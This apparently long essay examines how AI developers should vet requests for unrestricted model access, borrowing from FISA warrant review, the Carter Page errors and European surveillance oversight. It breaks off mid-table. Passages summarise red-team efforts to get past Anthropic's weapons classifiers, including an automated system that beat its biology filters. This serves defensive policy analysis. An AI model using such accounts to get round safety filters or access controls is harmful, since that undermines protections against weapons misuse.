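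Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because a policy that lists "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams" separately gives readers little reason to think a rival's executive is an insider. Whether Anthropic broke its promise is less clear, because that depends on the cloud companies' actual defences, and neither man could show much evidence about them in public.

Another commenter pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's account. If the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, a promise to stop criminals may not be worth much. The two-party rule is meant for this case, since a criminal with one stolen account still needs a physical key and a second person's consent. A developer should publish roughly how many people can request access and how many can approve it, because those numbers determine how many accounts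 would be useful to an attacker.

The July 2026 policy recommends much more once AI can do the work of top research teams. Controls should then hold against malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. This too is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. Its own commitments focus on surveillance. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. In August 2026, its monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is.

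### Applicants from outside

Most outside applicants want a model that blocks less, and few want the weights. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants on whether the organisation was trustworthy and whether its intended use was beneficial. In the version of the scheme it introduced in 2025, staff vetted each applicant by hand, looking for a legitimate organisation with basic security and a record of following Anthropic's rules. The scheme was open only to organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic. Approved users got exemptions from particular filters, which Anthropic could switch back on if it saw misuse or work outside the exemption.

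These criteria focus more on the applicant than on the work. Anthropic did require a legitimate business need, but a respectable company with such a need can still ask for more access than its work requires. Exemptions from particular filters help limit access to what a company needs, since a vaccine company, for example, has no use for a model that writes software exploits.

An existing relationship is good evidence that an applicant is genuine, because an impostor can't easily fake years of ordinary use, but requiring one shuts out new firms, small laboratories and anyone who buys from a competitor. The newer programmes, such as Anthropic's for security firms and OpenAI's for biologists, are open to applicants without one and check their credentials instead. A security firm that Anthropic rejects can only reapply to Anthropic, so it has no independent appeal.

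According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic first offered its most capable cyber model, Mythos 5, by invitation instead of releasing it generally, after tests showed a large advance in the model's ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic also ran Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Invitations let a developer start with the people who maintain the most important software. But they leave no record of refusals, because organisations that aren't invited never make a request. Outsiders therefore can't work out an approval rate or learn why one company got in and its competitor didn't. By November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the successor, Mythos 5.2.

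How carefully a developer should vet applicants depends partly on what a dishonest one could do without approval, such as by getting past the model's filters. In a public challenge before the launch of ASL-3, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early set of Anthropic's filters. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four answered all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. Their answers were usually less detailed than an unrestricted model's, though Anthropic notes that participants tended to move on once they had a passing score.

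An exemption would have saved those four people the 50 hours and given them better answers. But if getting one takes only an afternoon of paperwork and a plausible website, attackers will apply for an exemption instead of trying to get past the classifiers. Anthropic's vetting should therefore be at least as hard to get past as its classifiers. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for stolen access keys on sale, particularly those from exempted organisations.

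The 50-hour figure is already out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had attacked three generations of its biology filters on eight questions. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of filter and question, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. If attackers can build something similar, some won't apply for an exemption, and stricter vetting will do less to keep them out.

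### Access for evaluators

Outside evaluators need different access depending on what they want to learn. They can use the public model, with its filters in place, to test whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help. To learn what someone could do with stolen weights, they need an unrestricted version and ideally the ability to fine-tune it, as a thief could. They may also need to inspect the model's internal workings to find out whether it hides its abilities. The developer can provide all of this access on its own machines without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

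Evaluators who want to check the developer's own conduct also need access to staff and documents. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

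A developer has a conflict of interest when it decides on these requests, because a careful evaluator may embarrass it. It could refuse a critic on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the grounds were real. Anthropic's policy addresses this conflict for external reviewers of its risk reports. Their organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on its business. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, must approve the choice of reviewers. A similar rule would suit people who test the models.

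The European code also limits the developer's discretion. Developers that sign it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The developer still decides which evaluators qualify, but it can't meet the requirement by offering only the public model.

### Sorting the thousand requests

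Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests for an unrestricted model, ten of them bad, and its reviewers have time to read only 150 carefully. Suppose also that a careful reading catches 80% of bad requests, and that the other 850 requests get a quick check that catches 20%. If the reviewers choose the 150 at random, they should catch about three of the ten bad requests.

AI developers can do better by sorting requests first. A request might count as routine if it lasts no more than two weeks, stays on systems that record everything, gives no ability to copy or retrain the model, and does not involve weapons. Every other request is sensitive and gets a careful reading. The engineer's request for two weeks to build a misuse test is sensitive if the test covers weapons, even though the engineer is very probably honest. The table compares this rule with a broader and a narrower one, using invented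 numbers of bad requests in each tier.

| Which requests count as sensitive | Requests in the sensitive tier | Bad requests among them | Expected catches, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiers, 150 read carefully at random | none | none | 2.9 |
| Anything that mentions biology or security | 600 | 9 | 3.4 |
| Anything that fails one of the four conditions | 150 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Only requests that mention biological weapons | 30 | 3 | 4.3 |

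The broad rule puts nine of the ten bad requests in the sensitive tier, but the reviewers can read only a quarter of that tier carefully, so labeling a request sensitive achieves very little. The narrow rule lets them read every sensitive request and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the routine ones, but the 970 routine requests include seven of the bad ones. Even the best of the four rules leaves two bad requests in the routine tier. Routine access should therefore still expire and be logged, and someone should reread a sample of the approvals.

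A tier also determines how much access each approval gives, and Anthropic's contractor platforms gave too much. Everyone on them worked without the biology filters. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, though someone who only rates a fixed set of answers doesn't need to. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate attempts to test the models' defences.

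So nearly all the flagged conversations came from people whose job was to ask dangerous questions. A separate tier would have let them do that work and left the filters on for everyone else. The Next Web reported that Anthropic believes an attacker could probably have got into one of its vendors by taking a job as a tester, so this tier would also have needed the strictest vetting.

Approvals can be too narrow as well. If an engineer needs a separate permission for every experiment, they may start asking for everything in advance, or borrow a colleague's session to avoid the wait. The log then contains many narrow approvals that don't match what people are doing. A single permission for a defined project with a fixed end date is easier to follow and check.

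Applicants learn which requests count as routine. An engineer who wants 90 days of access can file seven routine requests for two weeks each, so the software that sorts requests should add up each person's recent access and move a request to the sensitive tier when the total passes a limit. Where possible, it should sort by facts that the developer's own systems record, such as the model version, the machine and the length of access, rather than by the purpose of the work, which only the applicant supplies.

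## The standard to meet and the evidence to demand

Sorting requests sends the riskiest ones to a reviewer who has time to read them, but the reviewer still needs to know what the applicant has to show. An evidentiary standard sets how strongly the facts must support a request before the reviewer may grant it. Courts and police forces have used several such standards for decades, and AI developers have mostly used the weakest.

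### From a stated reason to necessity

The least demanding standard is a stated reason. The applicant writes down why they want access, and the reviewer checks that the reason makes sense.

Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, tried a slightly stricter version during a six-month trial of an AI platform with 300 users, which Huijts and Suilen (2025) describe in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*. Anyone who wanted to connect their own software directly to the models had to describe the project, show that they had first experimented with AI on their own computer, estimate their usage and get a supervisor's support. The technical team usually approved good requests within one or two working days. Some requests came from students with well-planned thesis projects, while others amounted to "please unlock GPT-5" with no plan. The team turned some applicants down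 because they had not justified the request or tested anything locally.

Huijts and Suilen, who ran the trial, thought that having to give reasons made people consider whether they needed an expensive model. But the team had no written criteria, its threshold varied between requests, and it kept records only in email. This did little harm at Fontys, where the main concerns were cost and privacy and each approved applicant got a budget of $10. A developer that handled requests for an unrestricted model this way would make similarly uneven decisions, and its mistakes could do far more harm.

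Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts, not just a hunch. In the US, a police officer must be able to point to facts that suggest a crime before briefly stopping someone in the street. The FBI's rules include a similar step, according to *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI’s Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). Agents can open a preliminary investigation on "any allegation or information" about a possible crime or threat. They need an "articulable factual basis" to open a full investigation, which they must do before they can apply for a wiretap.

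A wiretap requires probable cause, which means enough evidence to make the claim fairly probable. US courts have refused to set a numerical threshold. For surveillance under the FISA statute, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or place in question.

Necessity with proportionality adds two requirements. Access is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the harm it may cause. British commissioners apply both tests to surveillance warrants. US law includes part of the necessity test, since a senior FBI official must certify that agents can't reasonably get the information by normal methods. A request can fail these tests even with overwhelming evidence behind it. The police may be certain that a suspect uses a particular phone but have no need to tap it, because the phone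 company's records would tell them what they want to know.

A reviewer of requests for AI access usually has no suspect, so the standards have to apply to the applicant's own claims. The table applies them to the claims of the engineer who wants two weeks with an unrestricted model to build a misuse test.

| Standard | The reviewer may grant the request if |
|---|---|
| Stated reason | the form gives a sensible reason, such as "building a misuse test" |
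| Reasonable suspicion | specific facts point to a real project, such as an entry in the company's project register |
| Probable cause | the evidence makes it fairly probable that the engineer works on the project and will use the model for it |
| Necessity with proportionality | the evidence also shows that no safer model or shorter period would do, and that the test is worth the risk |

### Who has to prove what

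The applicant normally bears the burden of proof. The target of a wiretap doesn't have to prove their innocence, and a judge who is unsure whether the government has met the standard should refuse. An AI reviewer should likewise refuse or ask for more evidence when an essential point in the file is unresolved.

How sure the reviewer needs to be before approving a request depends on the harm from a wrong approval, *A*, and the harm from a wrong refusal, *R*. Approving is better when the probability that the request is good is above *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*). If a wrong approval does 999 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which is plausible when the request is for a copy of the weights, the reviewer should be more than 99.9% sure that the request is good.

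This makes probable cause a poor test of an AI request as a whole. Of the hypothetical developer's 1,000 requests, 990 are good, so the reviewer can be 99% sure that any given request is good before opening it, and even a blank form would pass. Hardly anyone is a foreign agent, however, so nearly all of a judge's confidence that someone is one has to come from the evidence.

The developer can avoid the problem by applying the standard to each claim in the file separately. The engineer is very probably honest, but honesty doesn't show that an older model would be inadequate or that the job takes 14 days. If the box for either point is empty, the engineer hasn't met the burden of proof.

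A heavy burden of proof also leads to wrong refusals, especially of people who do good work but have little paperwork. Accepting other kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does for security firms without an accreditation, seems better than lowering the standard, because the applicant still has to prove the same thing.

### Rules that make refusal possible

In January 2025, the FISA court rejected the proposed use of a surveillance technique because, ODNI reported, it did not meet the statute's requirements. The judge could decide this by comparing the proposal with the law, without having to consider whether the officials were honest or the intelligence would have been valuable.

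Refusing a request is much harder under a vague standard, such as the one Anthropic planned in 2024, based on trustworthiness and benefit. The reviewer has to tell an applicant that they seem untrustworthy or that their work isn't worth much. Most people will avoid that conversation if they can, particularly with a colleague they see regularly. It is much easier to cite a specific rule and write, "You asked to copy the weights to a laptop, and we never allow that."

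A developer could adopt a few fixed rules for access to unrestricted models, such as refusing any request that has no end date, that would move weights outside the secure environment, or that comes from someone who hasn't tried a safer model first. Fixed rules will sometimes block a good request, so someone should be able to grant written exceptions. Applicants also need to know the rules. The US government hasn't published the criteria it uses for frontier AI models, so developers can't tell in advance which requests will fail.

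Even when the rules are definite, the decision depends on the facts the applicant supplies. A judge who applies the law correctly to a false account can approve something the law forbids.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FISA court let the FBI monitor Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The FBI suspected he was acting for Russia. In August its lawyers had thought it a "close call" whether they had probable cause, and they did not apply to the court. In September the FBI's investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, told the Senate that these reports played a "central and essential role" in the decision to apply (*DOJ OIG FISA Report*, 2019).

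So the standard restrained the FBI for about a month, but then a single source was enough to meet it. The application relied entirely on Steele for its claim that Page was coordinating with the Russian government over the election, and the FBI had nothing to corroborate his specific allegations about Page.

DOJ OIG found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier reports had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", but it had corroborated only some of them, and nobody had used his information in a criminal proceeding. Steele's handling agent said he would not have approved the sentence, but nobody had asked him. The application also left out that Steele had called one of his key sources a "boaster" who might embellish. It quoted remarks by Page that seemed to support the FBI's theory but omitted others in which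 he denied meeting the Russians named in Steele's reports.

Another omission is more worrying for anyone who designs a review, because a lawyer had asked the right question about it but had asked the team that wanted the warrant. Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI used those dealings as evidence against him. In September 2016 the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked the FBI's case agent whether Page had any relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had given the FBI the correct dates a month earlier.

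More senior officials than usual read this application before it went to the court. They all read the same incomplete account, so the extra signatures added very little protection.

The court approved the FBI's requests to renew the surveillance in January, April and June 2017, even as the case for it was getting weaker. All three applications repeated the original seven errors, and DOJ OIG found ten more, making 17 by the last. Early in 2017 the FBI had interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted parts of his reports. The agents did not tell the department's lawyers about the contradictions, and the later applications left them out.

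Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone, though he did not find their explanations satisfactory. An FBI lawyer who worked on the last renewal later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. Horowitz declined to speculate about whether the court would have decided differently with accurate facts. All four applications count as successes in the approval statistics, but the Justice Department concluded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two, as the FISA court noted in its *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020).

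### Twenty-nine more applications

The Inspector General's office looked at other cases because one politically explosive case might have been an exception. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) covered 29 of the 3,399 applications that the FBI had made for surveillance of Americans over five years. Auditors visited eight FBI offices and chose the 29 by judgement, not at random, so the results can't support an estimate of the error rate for all 3,399.

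The auditors compared each application with its accuracy file, called the Woods File, where the agent must keep a document supporting every factual statement. Four of the 29 files were missing. For the other 25, the auditors found an average of about 20 problems per application, and about 65 in the worst one.

The FBI and the Justice Department then did their own review and reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications. The department considered four of them material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined that decision. In another 209 cases, the FBI's records supported the statement, but the agent had not put adequate support in the file.

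The FBI presented these results as reassuring, pointing out that reviewers had flagged 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications. That is an error rate of 2.4%, or between four and five errors per application on average.

Of the 205 errors that the department considered immaterial, 80 were wrong dates or typing mistakes. The other 125 included unsupported statements, facts credited to the wrong source and facts that differed from the supporting document. In one case the FBI told the court that a target had flown home from the country whose spies it was worried about, but the supporting document named a country on another continent. A judge might have considered that error material, and the department that decided otherwise was also the applicant. DOJ OIG did not assess for itself which errors were material.

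The audit is weaker evidence about omissions, the worst problem in the Page case. The auditors checked whether the files supported what the FBI had written, but did not look for relevant facts it had left out. An application could therefore pass the audit and still mislead the court. The results show that sloppy checking went well beyond the Page case, but not how often an omission changed a decision.

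### Checking the facts

The FBI introduced accuracy files in 2001, after the FISA court complained about errors in 75 applications. The case agent collects a document for each factual statement in the application, and a supervisor checks that the documents support the statements. Both then sign a form. If the application relies on an informant, someone responsible for that informant must also confirm the description of the informant's reliability.

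An accuracy file can reveal a wrong date or an exaggerated claim about a source, but it gives much less protection against a source who is wrong. DOJ OIG explains that under the FBI's rules, an agent who quoted an informant had to prove only that the informant had said it. A document showing that Steele had reported a secret meeting was enough, whether or not the meeting had happened.

DOJ OIG also couldn't tell whether supervisors had compared the statements with the documents, because it generally found no record of the check beyond a signature. Agents and supervisors who already believe in a case are likely to read an ambiguous document as support for it. DOJ OIG recommended better records of what supervisors check and asked the FBI to consider having someone independent verify the file.

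The FISA court responded to these failures with several orders. On 17 December 2019 it told the government to explain how it would make sure the FBI's applications were accurate and complete. In March 2020 it barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their FISA work from preparing new applications. It also required the FBI to attest that each application fairly reflected any information that might cast doubt on it. In April, after the auditors' first findings, the court asked the department to assess whether the errors in the 29 applications had invalidated any of its approvals.

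The attestation matters most when nobody represents the other side, since the applicant may be the only person who knows the unfavourable facts. An amicus can test only the evidence that reaches the court. Horowitz had recommended changing the FBI's request form so that agents would have to list anything that tended to disprove their claim or cast doubt on an informant. A specific question is better than a general duty of honesty because an agent can persuade himself that an awkward fact isn't relevant, but will find it harder to write "none" when the form asks for such facts directly.

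The FBI also changed who swears to the accuracy of the application. Until July 2021 it was usually a headquarters manager who had little direct knowledge of the case and relied on the field office. Now it is normally the agent working on the case. An AI developer should likewise have the application signed by the engineer who will use the model, because a department head who signs for 40 people can truthfully say that they didn't know the details.

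Verification can catch bad requests that careful reading cannot. Suppose six of the developer's ten bad requests look fine on paper because the applicants lied or left something out. A reviewer who reads perfectly but checks nothing can catch at most the other four. If independent checks expose half of the six, the catch rate rises from 40% to 70%.

Reviewers can't check everything, and checking a few facts at random is inefficient. The 14 FBI applications had about 190 statements each. At an error rate of 2.4%, a reviewer who checked ten statements at random would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding an error. It makes more sense to check the fact that would change the decision if it were false. In the Page case this was Steele's reliability, which a reviewer could have checked by phoning his handler.

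A request for AI access contains far fewer facts. For an engineer's request, the reviewer can look up the project, read the log of the engineer's earlier access and send a few sample questions to the safer model. For an outside applicant, the reviewer could call the institution on a number from a public directory, since an impostor could put their own number on the form. A well-written research plan is poor evidence now that an AI model can produce one in seconds.

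### Written findings

A reviewer who has checked the facts should write down what they found on each criterion, even when they approve the request. Most organisations explain only their refusals, but the review exists to prevent wrong approvals, and nobody can investigate one if the only record is a ticked box.

In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that Bulgarian law did not adequately protect people against arbitrary secret surveillance. Judges there had approved surveillance for years without proper explanations. Two lawyers and two related non-governmental organisations brought the case. According to the court's *Information Note on the Court’s case-law 258* (2022), they claimed only that their work put them at risk of surveillance, not that anyone had spied on them.

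Strasbourg Observers (2022), a blog about the court's judgments, quotes the court's finding that Bulgarian judges gave "no proper reasons" for the vast majority of surveillance warrants over a decade. The reasons they did give were "blanket and generalised". The court connected this with other weaknesses, including the judges' shortage of resources and the high percentage of requests they approved. The approval rate was thus one piece of evidence among several, and it looked worse because the decisions showed so little sign that the judges had considered the particular request.

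Requiring reasons isn't enough, because the Bulgarian judges had written some. A useful test is whether the reasons would fit equally well in a different file. "The applicant has a legitimate need and the risks are acceptable" fails, because it would fit all 1,000 requests, including the ten bad ones. A better reason is "The public model refused 36 of the 40 sample questions", which is specific to one request and which someone else can check.

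Specific findings also help the reviewer. A reviewer who has to explain in writing why an older model would not be adequate may notice that the applicant never did. Over time, the findings also let a developer check whether two reviewers are applying the same threshold, which Fontys could not easily have done from emails. Huijts and Suilen recommended standard request forms, documented criteria and explanations for applicants who are turned down.

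Writing findings for 1,000 requests at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. The 150 sensitive requests alone would take 25 hours a year, which is little time for access of this kind. Routine requests could have a shorter form.

### A model application

The engineer's request might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | What the engineer writes | What the reviewer can check |
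|---|---|---|
| Exact asset | The unrestricted version of the model due for release on 30 March. Text questions and answers only, with no access to the weights and no further training. | The model version and the permissions that the software would grant |
| Purpose | A test of 200 questions to measure how much the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The release committee needs the results by 20 March. | Whether the committee asked for the test |
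| Why lesser access will not do | The public model refused 36 of 40 sample questions. Last year's unrestricted model answers them, but its score would not show what the new model can do. | The transcripts, and whether the older model would do for part of the work |
| People | The engineer and one chemist. No contractors and no AI agents. | Staff and training records |
| Environment | Isolated machines that log every exchange. Only the two named people can open the saved answers. | The permissions on the folder |
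| Duration | 14 days, from 2 to 15 March | The project plan |
| Facts against granting it | The answers may contain real help with weapons. In November the engineer left a restricted session unlocked. A colleague thinks last year's test is good enough. | The incident log, and a short talk with the colleague |

Applicants will most want to leave the last row blank. The developer should make it safe to fill in by discussing mistakes that applicants disclose and treating concealed ones as serious breaches. The unlocked session is hardly a reason to refuse access, but it might justify setting the machines to lock automatically after a few minutes.

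Under the project plan, the engineer will spend nine days writing and correcting questions and five days running the finished test. The older unrestricted model is good enough for the first nine days. Access to it also needs approval because it could help an attacker, but it adds less risk than access to the company's newest model. The reviewer approves the older model for nine days and the newest one for five. With two people on the project, that cuts access to the newest model from 28 person-days to ten, and the committee still gets its results on time.

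The reviewer's findings could be as short as this: "The release committee confirmed that it needs the test. I read the 40 transcripts, and the public model refuses too many questions to be useful. The older model will do for drafting, so I have limited the new one to 11–15 March. The colleague objected that last year's test covers the same chemicals, but the chemist showed me 60 questions on topics it missed."

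If the test runs late and the engineer asks for another week, the reviewer should check these findings again rather than copy them into a new form. The FBI's rules required agents to verify old facts again at every renewal, but the agents on the Page case repeated seven errors three times. By 16 March the engineer might have a new team member, or the committee might already have learned what it needs to know from the first results.

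## Who decides, and whether they can refuse

In the model application, the reviewer cut access to the newest model from 28 person-days to ten. Even with good documentation, a reviewer who reported to the manager waiting for the test results might have approved all 28 to avoid annoying that manager.

A reviewer needs four things to be able to refuse a request that ought to fail. The first is independence from the applicant, so that refusing doesn't put the reviewer's pay, promotion or targets at risk. The second is enough technical knowledge to understand what the access would allow, for example that someone with permission to retrain a model can also remove its safeguards. The third is full access to the facts, so that the reviewer can look things up instead of relying on what the applicant chose to include. The fourth is the power to make a refusal binding, so that the access stays closed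 unless an appeal succeeds.

Strength in three of these doesn't make up for lacking the fourth. The judges in the Carter Page case were independent and could refuse, but they didn't have the facts. An executive can ignore a panel of experts who know everything about a request but can only give advice.

### The British, Dutch and Canadian reviewers

Britain, the Netherlands and Canada each give a reviewer outside the intelligence services the power to stop surveillance before it starts. A minister normally approves the surveillance first, and the reviewer then checks that decision. The British call this the "double lock".

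| | UK Judicial Commissioners | Dutch TIB | Canada's Intelligence Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One current or former senior judge | Two members with judicial experience and one technical expert | One retired judge |
| Appointment | By the Prime Minister, on the joint recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | By the government, after nomination by the lower house of parliament | By the government, on the Prime Minister's recommendation |
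| Term | Three years, renewable | Six years, renewable once | Up to five years, renewable once |
| Question | Was the minister entitled to find the warrant necessary and proportionate? | Was the minister's approval lawful? | Were the minister's conclusions reasonable? |
| Effect of a refusal | No warrant, unless the chief commissioner approves it | No surveillance, though ministers can appeal in some cases | The authorisation does not take effect |
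| Published reasons | General approach only | Summaries of some refusals | Redacted decisions |

British commissioners have strong protection against dismissal. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, both Houses of Parliament must vote to remove one before the end of a term, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. Their protection is weaker at reappointment, because a commissioner who wants another three years needs the Prime Minister to agree. This probably matters less to a retired judge than it would to an employee in mid-career.

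A government can also put pressure on a reviewer through its budget. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants that the commissioners check, also sets their office's budget. For 2025/26 IPCO received £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although requests for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. Nothing suggests that the cut was a punishment, but a minister who disliked the commissioners' decisions could make their work harder without dismissing anyone. The TIB gets its €2.15 million from the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, rather than from the two ministries whose requests it reviews.

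Under the British Act, commissioners must not "unduly impede the operational effectiveness" of the intelligence services or the police in most of their work, but the Act lifts this duty when they decide whether to approve a warrant. Many companies give their reviewers similarly conflicting duties. An AI developer that expects its security staff to help launch models on time should lift that expectation when they review access requests.

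The three countries handle technical competence differently. The Dutch expert has a vote. British judges can consult a Technology Advisory Panel, but the panel doesn't decide anything. In 2024 its six members, including the chair, came from universities, government and industry. According to IPCO's *Authorisations*, the judges also train before they start and meet every quarter to discuss new threats and technology. Canada has one commissioner, a retired judge.

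A Dutch case from 2025 shows why expertise matters. The military intelligence service asked to use its hacking power, but its request didn't describe the specific technical risks. The committee knew from its own work that such risks existed, and refused because neither it nor the minister could judge whether the hacking was proportionate without a description of them. A judge who didn't know about the risks might have thought the file was complete.

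### Getting the facts

Canadian law requires the minister to give the Intelligence Commissioner the file. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a published decision from the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, records that the minister confirmed the commissioner had received everything the minister had. The file included an application with 14 annexes, among them letters from the organisations that wanted help and a report on the previous year's results.

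This stops a minister from hiding an awkward document, but it doesn't help if the agency never showed the minister the document. An AI developer would have the same problem if it promised its reviewer everything the applicant's manager had seen. The reviewer also needs direct access to the systems that hold the logs, staff records and model permissions.

British commissioners can compel public bodies to disclose documents, and in 2024 the chief commissioner had to use this power. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, inspectors noticed that some applications for activities overseas referred to assessments they hadn't seen. The Foreign Secretary refused to release the assessments, saying they fell outside the commissioner's remit, and offered a summary of their conclusions instead. No public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. He made a formal request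 to the next Foreign Secretary, who handed over the papers in September 2024.

The dispute concerned a later check rather than a warrant decision, but a similar one could arise in a prior review. IPCO holds that the overseer decides which documents are relevant, and that seems right. If applicants decide, they can withhold a document that would lead to a refusal. A reviewer of AI access can leave the request unapproved until the document arrives, which is simpler than making a formal demand.

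### Whether a refusal sticks

British commissioners review warrants using the principles that courts apply in judicial review, rather than deciding afresh whether they would have issued the warrant themselves. Those principles traditionally concern whether an official acted lawfully and rationally, so some people expected the check to be weak. IPCO's *Advisory Notice on the Approval of Warrants, Authorisations and Notices* (2018) explains how the commissioners would approach their decisions. The trade publication Computer Weekly reported that the notice went further than many commentators had expected in letting commissioners challenge whether a warrant was necessary and proportionate.

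A minister can't overrule a commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant. The Act lets the minister ask the chief commissioner, also a judge, to decide instead, unless the chief commissioner made the original refusal. The final decision therefore rests with someone who isn't seeking the surveillance.

Since July 2024, Dutch ministers have been able to appeal to the country's highest administrative court against refusals under a temporary law, which mainly covers investigations of countries with offensive hacking programmes. An appeal can correct a reviewer's mistake, as it did in 2025, but the possibility of one also makes refusing more work. The TIB used to explain the specific reason for a refusal. Now it has to cover every legal element, including those that raise no problem, in case the minister appeals. The TIB says this has lengthened its opinions, slowed some decisions and taken up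 a lot of staff time.

The possibility of an appeal also led the committee to take the unusual step of advising an applicant. It expected to refuse a renewal under the temporary law for an operation that had been running for years. It worried that the operation would have to stop during an appeal, which it thought could harm national security. So it contacted the intelligence service and suggested applying under the ordinary law as well. The service did, and the committee approved that application immediately and refused the other one. Its reason was serious, but suggesting a route to approval is normally the job of the applicant's own lawyers, and a reviewer who does it often will find it hard to stay neutral.

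### Who publishes reasons

Of the three, only Canada's commissioner routinely publishes full decisions, with secret passages removed. The Lux Ex Umbra blog post *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025) notes that the commissioner released decisions on all seven 2024 authorisations for the CSE, the country's signals intelligence agency, on the same day as the annual report. A later decision lists the agency's responses to the commissioner's earlier remarks as part of the file, so readers can see that the agency answered the criticisms.

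Publishing decisions is easier in Canada because there are far fewer of them. Narcity's *Intelligence commissioner decisions hit new high* reports that the commissioner received 14 authorisations in 2025 and approved 13 in full and one in part. Each can cover an agency's activities for up to a year. The TIB decides more than 14 requests on an average working day. It describes a few of its refusals in its annual report and puts some other details in a secret annex for a parliamentary committee. British commissioners must give written reasons for a refusal, but only to the person whose decision they refused to approve.

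An AI developer with 150 sensitive requests a year could publish a short summary of each decision without naming the applicant or describing a dangerous test. Applicants would learn more about the standard from even a few sample refusals than from a page of principles, and outsiders could see whether the reviewer ever turns down anyone important.

### Prosecutors and product teams

In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU Court of Justice had to decide how close a reviewer can be to the applicant. An Estonian prosecutor's office had authorised investigators looking into a series of thefts to obtain records of whom a suspect had phoned and where the phone had been. The records helped to convict the suspect. Estonia's Supreme Court asked whether the prosecutor's office was independent enough to authorise that access.

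The EU court held that it was not. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent body must approve access to such data beforehand. Whoever approves must be separate from the authority that wants the data, uninvolved in the investigation, and neutral between the investigators and the suspect. An Estonian prosecutor directs the investigation and may then argue the case at trial, and so has a stake in getting the evidence.

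Estonian law required prosecutors to act lawfully and to consider evidence both for and against the suspect. The court didn't think this was enough, because a duty to be fair does not put a prosecutor in a neutral position. A judge could not fix the problem by examining the permission at trial either, since prior review is supposed to stop unjustified access before it happens.

The ruling covers government access to phone data, so it doesn't bind an AI developer deciding who may use its models. But its reasoning still applies to a product team that approves its own requests. Suppose a product manager has promised to release a model on 30 March and needs the results of the engineer's misuse test first. Even if the manager is honest and knows the project better than anyone else, refusing access would delay the manager's own launch, and nobody involved in the decision represents the people who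 might suffer if the access went wrong.

Having the safety team decide helps only if that team isn't requesting the access. The engineer building the misuse test may well be on the safety team, and then its head has the same conflict of interest as the product manager. Sales staff also have a conflict when they review a customer's request for fewer safeguards. A developer should therefore identify who wants the access in each case and choose a reviewer whose work doesn't depend on the decision.

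The independent reviewer should also decide which requests get a full review. If a product team can label its own request routine, it can avoid the reviewer even if it has no power to approve requests. David Anderson, a British lawyer who reviewed the country's surveillance law for the government, supported a similar safeguard in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). He favored lighter rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but only if a Judicial Commissioner approved placing the data in that category.

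### What a second reviewer adds

A developer that doubts one reviewer's judgement may add another and require both to approve. Suppose each catches 60% of bad requests. Of the example's ten bad requests, four get past the first reviewer. If the second reviewer decides independently, they catch 60% of those four, and 1.6 get past both on average.

The calculation, 10 × 0.4 × 0.4, is correct only if the second reviewer decides independently of the first. If the second reviewer signs because a colleague already has, all four requests the first reviewer approved still get through. The record will show two approvals for each, which looks safer than one.

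Two reviewers may also each relax because the other is there. If their catch rates fall from 60% to 37%, about four bad requests get through, the same number as with one careful reviewer. The rules for what happens after a refusal matter as well:

| Arrangement | Bad requests that get through, out of ten |
|---|---|
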